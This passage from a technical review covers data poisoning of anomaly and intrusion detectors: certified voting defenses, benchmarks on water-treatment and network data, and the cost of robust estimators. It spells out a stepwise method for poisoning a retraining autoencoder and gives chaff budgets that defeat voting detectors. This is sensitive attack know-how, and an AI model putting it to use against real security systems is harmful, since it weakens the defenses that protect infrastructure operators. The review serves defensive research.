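Levine and Feizi tested the method on two image datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images, about 0.8% of the 60,000 in the training set. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, they certified at least half against only nine added images, about 0.02% of the 50,000 in the training set.

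Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar result for random samples. In the simplest case, an attacker replaces *r* of *n* training points, and each model trains on *s* draws. A model avoids all the replaced points with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ, so the attack can affect at most the remaining share of the votes. The verdict is safe as long as

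p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers before the attack. With 10,000 training points, 50 draws per model and a vote of 70% to 30%, the verdict withstands 44 replacements. The shares here are those of an infinitely large ensemble. A real ensemble only estimates them, so the certificate carries a small chance of error.

Jia and colleagues proved that no better threshold is possible without assumptions about the learning method. On MNIST, 91.1% of test predictions were both correct and certified against 100 changed training examples.

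Both certificates cover one prediction at a time. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms cares about how many verdicts a single batch of poison can change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate that number with an integer program. Because random sampling may put one point in many more models than another, they also replace bagging's random draws with draws determined by a hash, which lets the defender limit how many models any one point reaches.

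*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by using each training point in several models. The method splits the data into smaller partitions and trains each model on a fixed combination of them. A poisoned point reaches a fixed group of models, but some of these may already vote the way the attacker wants, so poisoning them gains the attacker nothing.

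### Certificates for unlabelled traffic

These certificates were developed for classifiers that learn from labelled examples, but the proof for partitioned voting doesn't depend on labels. It needs only a repeatable training procedure and a decision from each model, so it would also apply to anomaly detectors that each vote on whether to raise an alarm. The defender would have to rescale the features separately in each partition, because a single poisoned point could change every vote if all the models shared a mean and standard deviation computed from the whole data set.

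Levine and Feizi's second method, which defends against attacks that alter only labels, would not transfer to anomaly detection. It trains every model on all the unlabelled data and partitions only the labels, but in anomaly detection the attacker poisons the unlabelled data.

The loss of accuracy from partitioning depends on how much data a model needs. If a week of 2,016 five-minute readings from one link is divided among 50 detectors, each gets about 40. On clean data with a standard deviation of 10, their individual thresholds vary by about 3.7 from sample to sample, compared with 0.5 for one detector trained on the full week. The median of the 50 thresholds varies by only about 0.7, so voting recovers most of the precision.

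With 41 links, 40 readings are too few to invert even an ordinary covariance matrix. At the recommended five observations per feature, each detector needs 205 readings, which leaves enough data for nine detectors. Even a unanimous vote of nine withstands only four poisoned intervals, or 20 minutes of chaff. The MCD with *h* = 0.75*n* tolerates up to 42 hours of chaff before it breaks down, but its breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, not that a particular alarm will still sound, as the vote's certificate does.

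If each model needs *s* training points to work, no vote can certify robustness to poisoning of much more than a fraction 1/(2s) of the data, because the attacker has to poison only half of the models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defense can do fundamentally better. If the conjecture is true, partitioned voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as its models use the most data-efficient learning method. Making the learner more data-efficient would then improve robustness more than improving the vote.

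Voting also removes rare legitimate patterns. If a weekly backup occupies 12 intervals, at most 12 of 50 models have an example of it, and the other 38 may raise a false alarm every week. Even if a model needs only one example to learn that an event is normal, the hash scatters examples at random, so it takes about 37 intervals to reach a majority of the models. An attacker who knows the hash needs only 26 poison points, because each can be chosen to land in a different partition.

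Chaff also tends to arrive in long runs. Four hours of it cover 48 five-minute intervals, which a random hash would spread over about 31 of the 50 partitions, enough to control the vote. A defender could instead put each day of the week in its own partition. The four hours would then affect one of the seven detectors, or two if they crossed midnight, and an alarm that all seven would otherwise raise would survive poisoning on any three days. But the five weekday detectors could outvote the two weekend ones on what is normal for a Sunday. Neither arrangement works against an attacker who sends a little chaff every day.

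### Filtering malware with an ensemble

More recent designs use an ensemble to assess the training data as well as to combine predictions. *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data* (Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani, 2023) rates the risk of each training point by its distance from the boundaries between classes, and uses the ratings to divide the data among models. This method needs labelled classes, which a detector trained only on normal traffic doesn't have. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) also takes a risk-based approach to building an ensemble.

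*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, May 2026) uses an ensemble as a filter. The study simulates a security company that continually collects new Windows programs and retrains its malware detector on them. The attacker disguises working malware by adding material from harmless programs, such as whole file sections or entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses. The disguised malware poisons the training data if the company labels it as harmless.

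The table shows how the detector performed before and after training on this poison. Recall is the share of malware that it caught.

| Additions to each malicious file | Share of poison | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| 2 imports | 2.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.7% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

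The lightest disguise did the most damage, even though it produced less than half as much poison as the heaviest. Most of the harm came from a rise in the threshold, which made the detector miss more malware but raise fewer false alarms. The AUC stayed at about 0.992 throughout. When the company labelled the disguised files correctly, performance stayed stable.

The defense checks each new file with three models, which look at its byte frequencies, its text and library names, and its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files that used the heaviest disguise, which did much less damage than the lightest. Dolejš and colleagues also found import-table changes easy to detect from a file's structure, but they gave no filtering rate for the most damaging version.

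The structural model alone stopped 94.2% of the heavily disguised files, while the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%. Combining all three added only 1.4 percentage points to the structural model's result. The filter also rejected 15.5% of clean files. In a live system, some of those would be new kinds of legitimate software that the detector needs to learn.

The filter's models were trained on a separate labelled collection that the attacker had not poisoned, which the operator of an anomaly detector trained on unlabelled data may not have. The attacker also prepared the files against a different model and didn't adapt them to the filter. The test used a reduced set of 12,500 files and only one round of poisoning, so it didn't test the filter against an attacker who learns from each rejection and tries again.

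## Benchmarks of detectors trained on contaminated data

Benchmarks compare many detectors on the same contaminated data, so an operator can see whether an ordinary detector tolerates contamination as well as a hardened one. The contamination usually consists of recorded attacks that were not tailored to the detector.

### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

Ozbek and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind in August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. It uses SWaT, a dataset recorded at a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. Sensors report tank levels, flows and conductivity every second, and the log includes the state of the pumps and valves.

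The main data set held 449,919 readings of 44 features, 12% of them taken during attacks. Ozbek and colleagues assigned 70% of the readings at random to training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. The training part contained roughly 277,000 normal readings, which they contaminated in three ways:

- Random injection added attack readings picked at random from the training part, as if they were normal.
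- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the mean of the normal ones.
- Feature noise altered existing normal readings by random amounts, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each feature.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set, and they repeated everything with three random seeds. For each trained detector, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on clean, labelled validation data and applied it unchanged to the test data. The table gives averages over the seeds. The largest loss is the loss for the worst of the twelve combinations of method and amount, and the last column subtracts it from the clean score.

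| Detector | Clean F1 | Attacks missed, clean | Largest F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.746 |
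| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram-based (HBOS) | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based LOF | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Ozbek and colleagues trained the LSTM autoencoder on a separate, unbroken stretch of normal operation because it reconstructs windows of 30 successive readings. To save computing time, they trained LOF, the nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors, the one-class SVM and MCD on 50,000 random readings instead of the full set. The angle-based detector measures how much the directions from a reading to its neighbours vary, and HBOS builds a separate histogram for each feature.

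Ranking the detectors only by how much their scores fell would be misleading. The isolation forest's score didn't fall, but it missed 42% of attacks to begin with, and PCA's worst score was still higher than the isolation forest's best. The three lowest scores are close to 0.22, which a detector would get by raising an alarm on every reading.

Random injection of just 1% cut the scores of LOF, the nearest-neighbour detector and the angle-based detector to 0.398, 0.335 and 0.305. All three judge a reading by the training points closest to it, so a few stored examples of an attack can make that attack look normal, as Bhargava's estimate for LOF implied. The random split makes this more likely because it scatters the readings from a single attack between training and testing. Readings a second apart are often nearly identical, so a test reading can have near-copies among the injected ones. The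 losses are realistic if an attacker repeats an earlier attack, but probably too large for a new one.

The split also helps explain why random injection did more damage than targeted injection at low injection rates. At 1%, both methods add about 2,770 readings. Random injection draws them from every kind of attack, while targeted injection takes the 7% of attack readings closest to the normal mean. At 10%, each method uses 72% of the available attack readings, so the two sets largely overlap, and targeted injection also severely damaged some of the neighbour-based detectors.

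Feature noise unsurprisingly had little effect, because noise of that size adds about 2% to the variance of the altered readings and at most 0.2% to the variance of the whole training set. Shifting one sensor steadily in one direction, as a saboteur might, would be a very different test.

The LSTM autoencoder's result is hard to compare with the others. Ozbek and colleagues tested it on the second half of the attack recording but drew the readings they injected into its training data from the whole recording, so some of those readings could also appear in the test data.

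### Why MCD lost more than ordinary PCA

MCD was the only classical robust estimator in the benchmark, and its F1 score fell almost three times as much as ordinary PCA's. The added contamination equaled 10% of the clean set, or 9.1% of the total, while in theory MCD can withstand contamination of nearly half the data.

Ozbek and colleagues fitted MCD to about half of the data, the default in PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors. That subset was not too large and may have been too small for a plant that switches between several normal states as tanks fill and pumps start and stop. The most compact half could come mostly from one state, which would make the others look anomalous. The scikit-learn documentation recommends projection-pursuit methods for data with several modes. Li and Jin's rule for choosing the subset size kept nearly all of the observations when they applied it to data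 from normal operation at another water testbed.

Pumps and valves create a deeper problem for MCD. The theorem behind its high breakdown point assumes that no more than *d* points lie on any flat surface, where *d* is the number of features. A pump has only a few possible states. If one pump is off in more than half of the readings, all of those readings lie on a single flat surface, and any subset of them has a covariance determinant of zero. MCD selects the subset with the smallest determinant, so it can't distinguish between these subsets, whether clean or contaminated. Ozbek and colleagues removed seven features that never changed, but this doesn't solve the problem for pumps that seldom change. Before any contamination, the share of attacks MCD missed had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points between seeds, the highest of all eleven detectors. This is consistent with a partly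 arbitrary choice of subset but doesn't prove it.

Subsampling is a less likely cause. MCD trained on a random subsample of 50,000 points while PCA used the full set, but such a subsample contains the same share of contamination on average and is large enough for 44 features. The one-class SVM trained on a subsample of the same size and lost only 0.068.

Many SWaT attacks falsify a single water-level sensor, sometimes by only a millimetre a second, so some injected readings look normal and MCD won't reliably exclude them. PCA was trained on such readings too, but any contamination that gets into the fit weakens a Mahalanobis detector more. If normal readings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction and an attack shifts them by 0.3, the attack's Mahalanobis distance is 30. When similar readings make up 1% of the fitted data, the standard deviation rises to 0.031 and the distance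 drops to 9.4. The PCA residual only shrinks from 0.3 to 0.297, if the direction stays outside the normal subspace.

Ozbek and colleagues chose new thresholds on clean labelled data, which also worked against robust estimators. As in the single-link example, poison can raise the alarm threshold without changing the order of the scores. Choosing a new threshold on clean data undoes that damage, so the benchmark would record no loss. An operator without labels can't reset the threshold this way, and keeping it stable is one of the main benefits of a robust estimator. But the choice of thresholds can't explain MCD's own loss, which must come mainly from a worse ranking of attacks against normal readings.

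The benchmark did not include a Mahalanobis detector with an ordinary covariance matrix or a PCA detector with robust directions, so we can't tell whether the robust estimate hurt MCD or the Mahalanobis distance was a poor fit for this plant. Ozbek and colleagues also tuned PCA and the SVM but left MCD near its defaults, and they describe their results as evidence about particular configurations. The results show that MCD with near-default settings was a poor choice for these data, but they don't establish that robust covariance offers less protection than PCA against poisoning.

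### Network traffic gives other rankings

The isolation forest's perfect stability on SWaT does not hold on every data set. On one intrusion data set, the cleaning method of Masakuna and colleagues raised the forest's average F1 from 0.24 to 0.70, so contamination had presumably lowered the score a lot. On KDD data, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.56 with cleaning. A second table in the paper lists the large gain under KDD, apparently because its columns are shifted by one. Their training sets were also more heavily contaminated than those in the SWaT benchmark, by more than 40% in one case.

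Deep detectors vary just as much. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained six of them on three network data sets, with 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% attack traffic in the training data, and ran each combination 20 times. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 after training on clean data and on data with 12% attack traffic.

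| Detector | KDD Cup 1999 | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 94.7 / 82.6 | 89.4 / 83.7 | 49.5 / 35.0 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8 / 69.9 | 94.1 / 81.1 | 63.0 / 42.0 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 / 40.7 | 86.0 / 77.7 | 41.7 / 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 / 92.5 | 93.4 / 78.5 | 32.9 / 31.8 |
| DUAD | 96.6 / 88.0 | 91.7 / 91.5 | 67.5 / 43.7 |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7 / 81.7 | 94.4 / 82.1 | 61.7 / 24.8 |

DSEBM, which learns an "energy" score that is high for unusual traffic, lost the least on KDD Cup and the most on NSL-KDD, a version of KDD Cup without the duplicate records. Its result on the newest set barely changed, but it was low to begin with. A detector that flagged every connection in that test would score at least about 33.

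DUAD repeatedly clusters the training data and retrains on the tightest clusters, so it cleans the data during training. This worked almost perfectly on NSL-KDD. On the newest dataset, where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, its score fell by 24 points.

Most of the data behind the KDD Cup column is attack traffic, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the majority class "normal". The detectors therefore trained mostly on flood attacks, with ordinary traffic as the contamination.

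Average scores can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. When Nkashama and colleagues contaminated the newest data set with 1% botnet traffic, the autoencoder's F1 fell from 63 to 53, but it missed every botnet attack. When they used 5% mixed attacks instead, the autoencoder caught more of some attack types than before but wrongly flagged more normal traffic.

Several of the same researchers proposed a fix in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues, 2024). They added a penalty to the autoencoder's loss that pulls the compressed version of each training point towards a learned centre. With 12% contamination, the F1 score on KDD Cup was 93.3 with the penalty and 69.9 without. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the paper reports 42.0 with the penalty and 23.4 without, but this gain is less certain because the scores for the new version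 are identical to those the 2022 study reported for its autoencoder. That earlier autoencoder already had a similar penalty, yet the 2024 paper lists its KDD Cup scores under the version without one.

A defense that uses knowledge of where contamination comes from can outperform a general-purpose one. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, considered home and industrial devices that malware had infected before data collection began. They assumed the infected devices sit behind a minority of network gateways, and left out gateways whose models diverged from the rest. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, their method reached an F1 of 0.823, against 0.586 for the soft version of latent outlier exposure, which judges each training point separately. The advantage depends on the contamination staying concentrated, and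 an attacker with access to many gateways could spread it out.

The nominal level of contamination in a benchmark may also be wrong. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) notes that 122 of the 259 series in a standard Yahoo collection have anomalies in their training segments, so a supposedly clean baseline on those series is already contaminated. *SetAD* (2025) reports tests on six data sets with contamination rising from 2% to a nominal 20%. Every detector got worse at first, but some curves then levelled off because the data sets had no more anomalies to add.

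### Contamination from the detector's own mistakes

In all of these benchmarks, researchers fixed the amount of contamination in advance. When a detector retrains on its own verdicts, the amount depends on how many attacks it misses. Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, tested this with an autoencoder and Shyu and colleagues' PCA classifier. According to the slides from their talk, the detector classifies a batch of NSL-KDD traffic, adds some of the traffic it confidently accepted as normal to its training set, and retrains before the next batch. Missed attacks can therefore contaminate the next model, while false alarms keep useful examples of normal traffic out of the training set.

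In Madani and Vlajic's test, the autoencoder was over 15% more accurate than the PCA classifier and more stable as retraining went on, and contamination of its training set stayed just below 2%. This result need not contradict the SWaT benchmark, where the autoencoder lost far more performance than PCA, because the two tests measure different things. A detector that starts out more accurate lets fewer attacks into its training data, so it may never reach the level of contamination that would ruin it. The result therefore supports using an accurate detector in a retraining loop, but doesn't show that an autoencoder tolerates a given amount of contamination better than PCA does.

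### Designed poison on the same plant

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) also uses SWaT, but designs its poison for the detector, an autoencoder that retrains regularly. The attacker controls one sensor, knows everything about the detector and wants it to accept one particular attack, such as a false water level that makes a tank overflow. The operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poison must raise no alarm either. It must also not cause false alarms on normal data.

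Their simpler method works by interpolation:

1. Start from a normal stretch of signal and move it halfway towards the planned attack.
2. If the current detector raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. If it doesn't, add the altered signal to the training data, retrain the detector and take the next step from there.
4. Stop when the detector accepts the attack itself.

The other method follows the gradient of the attacker's objective. It computes the gradient by running training backwards to find how each change in the poison would alter the trained network.

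Interpolation succeeded for all seven planned attacks when the autoencoder processed two readings at a time, and six needed no more than three poisoned sequences. With windows of 30 readings, it still succeeded for six of the seven but needed between 5 and 39 sequences. Lowering the alarm threshold also made poisoning harder, and Kravchik and colleagues cut it to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms on SWaT.

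An operator who retrained only on readings that raised no alarm would remove most of the contamination in the SWaT benchmark. Ozbek and colleagues' autoencoder missed 20% of attacks when trained on clean data, so if it had screened a 10% injection first, only about 2% would have remained. Kravchik's poison is designed to pass this kind of screening. The benchmark is harsher than a real attack on a screened system because it includes undisguised attacks that screening would mostly catch, but it is also milder because nobody chose the injected readings to do the most damage. A detector's performance loss in the benchmark is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. The ranking is useful mainly to an engineer who builds a detector from old logs and worries that some attacks in them went unlabelled.

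A designed attack that fails is also weak evidence that a detector is robust. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Kravchik and colleagues, reported that poisoning worked for only four of ten SWaT attacks and concluded that detectors of this type "cannot easily be manipulated". The later version, which appeared ten months afterwards, did not keep that conclusion. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the later version used a different selection of attacks and simulated them differently.

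## What robust estimators cost on clean and operational traffic

An operator uses a robust estimator every week but may go years without an attack. On clean data, the estimator loses some information because it gives little weight to genuine readings that lie far from the rest. Statistical efficiency measures this loss as the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the estimator in use. At 50% efficiency, the operator needs twice as many readings for the same precision.

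### The price in training data

These are the efficiencies for large samples from a bell curve.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Readings needed, relative to the best estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 1.6 times |
| MAD | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Sₙ | 58% | 1.7 times |
| Qₙ | 82% | 1.2 times |
| Raw MCD, *h* = 0.5*n*, 2 / 10 features | 6% / 20.5% | 17 / 4.9 times |
| Raw MCD, *h* = 0.75*n*, 2 / 10 features | 26.2% / 45.9% | 3.8 / 2.2 times |
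| Reweighted MCD, *h* = 0.5*n*, 2 / 10 features | 45.5% / 82% | 2.2 / 1.2 times |

The figures for the median, the MAD and Sₙ come from a radio survey, *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky South of Declination* (2013), which used Sₙ because the MAD is so inefficient. Sₙ and Qₙ both measure spread by the differences between pairs of readings, so they need no estimate of the centre. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) gives Qₙ a breakdown point of about 50%, the same as the MAD's. Much of the MAD's inefficiency therefore comes from its simple formula rather than its robustness. Croux and Haesbroeck (1999) derived the variances for the MCD in *Influence function and efficiency of the minimum covariance determinant scatter matrix estimator*, and *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* lists the resulting efficiencies for the variances of single features.

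A detector on the single link, where readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, might train on 100 clean readings and set its alarm threshold three standard deviations above the center. The threshold then varies from one training set to the next by about 2.3 if the detector uses the mean and standard deviation, and by about 3.7 if it uses the median and MAD. With the median and MAD, it needs about 250 readings to reduce that variation to 2.3.

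If the threshold is too low as often as it is too high, the low values cause more extra alarms than the high values prevent. The detector should average 2.7 false alarms in a week of 2,016 readings, but it averages roughly 3.6 with the classical pair and 5.3 with the robust pair. To get back to 2.7, the operator has to raise the average threshold to about 131 with the classical pair or 132 with the robust pair. With a full week of independent training readings, the difference almost disappears.

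Short windows also make the rescaled MAD too small on average. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) showed this in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* by simulating ten million samples of each size up to 100. The shortfall is 8.5% for ten readings and 2% for forty, according to their fitted formula. A detector that keeps a separate baseline for each hour of the week, with ten weeks of history, would have ten readings per baseline and therefore the 8.5% shortfall. Dividing the MAD by a published correction factor removes the bias but not the scatter.

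These figures all assume Gaussian data, but traffic often has heavier tails. For a Laplace distribution, the median is twice as efficient as the mean, and the MAD's efficiency relative to the standard deviation rises from 37% to 60%. The Gaussian table therefore probably overstates how much precision an operator loses.

### A threshold made for another estimator

Heavy tails cause a different problem, because the usual multipliers assume a normal distribution. On clean Laplace data, an alarm set at the mean plus three standard deviations goes off for 0.7% of readings, or about 14 times a week. An alarm set at the median plus three rescaled MADs goes off for 2.3%, or about 46 times a week. The standard deviation grows with the tails, which raises the threshold and partly offsets the error from assuming normality, while the MAD mostly reflects the middle of the data. ANTIDOTE had the same problem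 when it tried the Q-statistic on robust residuals.

Skewed data have a similar effect. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) warn in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* that the standard boxplot rule typically flags many regular points when the distribution is skewed, because it allows the same margin above and below the middle half of the data. They recommend adjusting the margins with a robust measure of skewness.

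To fix this, the threshold can be taken from the scores themselves, for example at the level that 0.5% of the training readings exceed, but this gives up much of the protection against poisoning. An attacker who poisons 11 of the five-minute intervals in a week, less than an hour of traffic, can set that threshold almost anywhere. ANTIDOTE avoids this by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution through the median and MAD, but the chosen distribution may be wrong.

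With several features, even normal data can produce too many alarms. In *Multivariate Outlier Detection With High-Breakdown Estimators*, Cerioli (2010) simulated clean data and applied the reweighted MCD with chi-square thresholds intended to give a 1% chance of flagging anything. The table shows how often the method flagged at least one outlier, with *h* at its most robust setting.

| Features | 90 observations | 200 observations | 400 observations |
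|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| 15 | 88% | 13% | 4% |

Points that the reweighting step keeps have pulled the estimate towards themselves, so their distances tend to be small, while the points it drops behave more like new observations and have larger distances. Cerioli used a separate reference distribution for each group, and the error rate at 90 observations fell to between 1.3% and 1.5%.

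Robustness causes only part of this problem. A new event with 15 features should have an average squared distance of 15, but the average is about 18.5 when the distance is measured using an ordinary mean and covariance fitted to 90 observations. Any detector fitted to a short window of data needs a correction for this, robust or not.

Cerioli wanted to detect fraud in European Union trade, where investigators face hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets and false signals would make serious investigation impractical. In another example, the chi-square thresholds rejected some of 100 genuine Swiss banknotes, each described by six measurements, while the corrected threshold accepted all 100.

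### Backups look like chaff

Suppose a backup runs for the same two hours every night and keeps traffic on a link at 150, and traffic stays around 100 the rest of the week. The backup fills 84 of the 1,008 ten-minute intervals, or 8% of the training data. It raises the mean and standard deviation enough to put the threshold at about 155, so the backup triggers no alarms. With the median and MAD, the threshold is about 135, and the detector raises 84 false alarms a week.

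No setting of the estimator fixes this without also letting in poison, because 84 intervals of chaff at 150 would give exactly the same training data. The classical detector that accepts the backup also misses a flood of that size at noon. Distinguishing the backup from an attack requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the backup schedule. The operator can use the schedule to fit a separate baseline for those hours, but this leaves fewer readings for each fit and gives an attacker who knows the schedule a good time to send a flood.

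Flash crowds, in which many legitimate visitors suddenly arrive at one site, are harder because they follow no schedule. If they recur often enough, a classical detector learns to accept them, but a robust one keeps raising alarms until they make up a large share of the data.

Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that outliers need not be errors. In their star-cluster example, four giant stars make an ordinary regression line slope the wrong way. A robust line follows the main group and lies far from the giants, which are correct observations of another kind of star. They advise investigating such points rather than simply deleting them. An analyst can do that for 47 stars, but a detector that retrains automatically each week gives less weight to unusual points, usually without anyone looking at them.

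Robust estimators can also miss a feature's normal variation. If a link is idle for two thirds of the week and busy every night, more than half of its readings are zero, so its MAD is zero too. A detector that builds its normal subspace from directions of large MAD tends to leave that link out, so the link's nightly traffic ends up in the residual and can raise false alarms. MRCD can instead make anomalies harder to detect, because its regularization widens the narrowest directions, where a broken correlation would otherwise stand out.

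### Computing time and the length of the window

For a backbone with a few dozen links, computing time is a minor concern. With 54 links, ten rounds and 20 angles per step, ANTIDOTE's grid search computes 43,200 MADs, each over 2,016 intervals, to find four directions. That is far more work than a single PCA, but it should take a modern computer seconds or minutes, and the operator retrains once a week. FAST-MCD with 500 random starts fits a thousand covariance matrices in its first stage, while DetMCD starts from six estimates.

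The amount of data is a tighter limit. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) wanted to analyze the flows between every pair of routers on Geant, the European research backbone, but left this data set out because PCA would have needed at least 23 days of data. The 552 flows had four measurements each, which made 2,208 columns, and PCA needs at least as many 15-minute intervals as columns. An MCD with the recommended five observations per feature would need 115 days. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise switching to robust principal components or MRCD above about 20 dimensions anyway.

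### False alarms on two research backbones

Ringberg and colleagues ran ordinary PCA on one week of traffic from Abilene and Geant in November 2005. They used the entropy of addresses and ports, which falls when traffic concentrates on a few of them, instead of traffic volumes. They inspected a large sample of the alarms by hand. Their "false-positive rate" is therefore the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal events that raised an alarm, and they could not count the anomalies that PCA missed.

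That share depended heavily on the number of principal components in the normal subspace. For Geant's routers, it ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number varied between two and six. For Geant's input links, it rose from 9.2% with six components to 31.6% with eight. The best number also differed between networks, and the standard rules for choosing it did poorly. One rule selected no components for Abilene's routers.

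Robust PCA also requires choosing the number of components, and replacing the variance with the MAD doesn't help with that choice. This makes it harder to measure how much robustness worsens performance. If one or two extra components can triple the share of false alarms, a comparison that gives both detectors the same number may mostly reflect which detector that number suits. Ringberg and colleagues attribute the strong early results for PCA to its inventors' familiarity with the method and the data, and later studies reused the same software and settings.

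Whether some of the alarms were false was a matter of judgement. Many alarms came from links or flows with so little traffic that a single large file transfer changes it sharply. Ringberg and colleagues counted these as false because operators would not care about them. A robust estimator would not remove such alarms, since it keeps rare transfers on a quiet link from shaping its model of normal traffic, and they would still be flagged as anomalies.

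The Geant data also included contamination that no attacker caused. On November 15, 2005, a series of outages left only two routers carrying any traffic. During the first outage, 75 of the 77 input links carried nothing, but PCA flagged fewer than 13% of them. Ringberg and colleagues concluded that the outage had added so much variance that PCA included it in the normal subspace. A few intervals out of nine days would hardly move a median, so a robust estimator might have been useful here even without an attack.

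Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found this explanation trivial. They argued that whenever a detector of this kind misses an anomaly, part of the anomaly lies in the normal subspace. But an outage can lie there either because it pulled the subspace towards itself or because a simultaneous drop on every link resembles an ordinary quiet night. Robust estimation helps only in the first case. Refitting PCA without the outage would have distinguished the two cases, but Ringberg and colleagues did not report doing so.

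### Three weeks on a Swiss network

Brauckhoff and colleagues had tried PCA on their own data and found it useless. They recorded three weeks of traffic in August 2007 on one link of SWITCH, a medium-sized Swiss provider, taking 28 measurements every 15 minutes. They trained on the first two days and labelled anomalies by inspection. The table gives results for the 28 anomalies in UDP traffic. A correctly calibrated score would average zero on the training data.

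| Version | Anomalies detected | False-alarm rate | Average training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 90% | 49% | 10.6 |
| Daily and weekly pattern removed | Over 95% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Three successive intervals modelled together | 97% | 16% | 0.4 |
| Pattern removed, two intervals modelled together | 93% | Under 7% | Not given |

They traced the failure to correlation over time. PCA ignores the order of the intervals, even though each one resembles the one before. Their remedy, based on the Karhunen–Loève expansion, joins successive intervals into one long row before applying PCA, so the model also captures how traffic usually changes from one interval to the next.

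They blamed the bad detection partly on the shifted scores, but a constant shift leaves an ROC curve unchanged, so the shift is better read as a symptom. The gain must have come from ranking anomalies better against normal traffic. For the same reason, a robust threshold would have recentred the scores without fixing the detector. Like the mean and variance, the median and MAD ignore the order of the readings.

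Combining the two remedies requires more training data. Three intervals of 28 measurements make 84 columns, and five observations per column come to more than four days of data, twice what Brauckhoff and colleagues used. The longer rows also spread poison, because each poisoned interval appears in three of them. Chaff scattered over 10% of the intervals can therefore contaminate almost 30% of the rows and defeat an MCD with *h* = 0.75*n*.

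Correlation between readings also changes the efficiency calculation. If each five-minute reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one and the correlation fades geometrically, a week of 2,016 readings estimates the mean about as precisely as 106 independent ones, so the small-sample drawbacks of the median and MAD apply again. A longer window would help if traffic stayed the same, but on the Swiss link the models that used four or more intervals did worse, mostly from the end of the second week onwards. Brauckhoff and colleagues suspected that traffic had drifted away from the training data. An operator who uses older data to make up for low efficiency is exposed to more of that drift.

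Even the best version had an uncomfortably high false-alarm rate of 7%, or about 47 alarms a week on one link. The choice between a classical and a robust estimator seems less important than the improvement from 49% to 7%, though nobody tested a robust estimator on this traffic.

### Robustness or a different detector?

Nelson called ANTIDOTE's small loss on clean traffic insignificant, whereas MCD's clean F1 score on the SWaT water-treatment data was well below PCA's. ANTIDOTE and PCA both score events by their distance from a subspace, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of robustness. Robustness alone may not explain the gap between MCD and PCA, because they differ in the kind of anomaly score as well as in the estimator.

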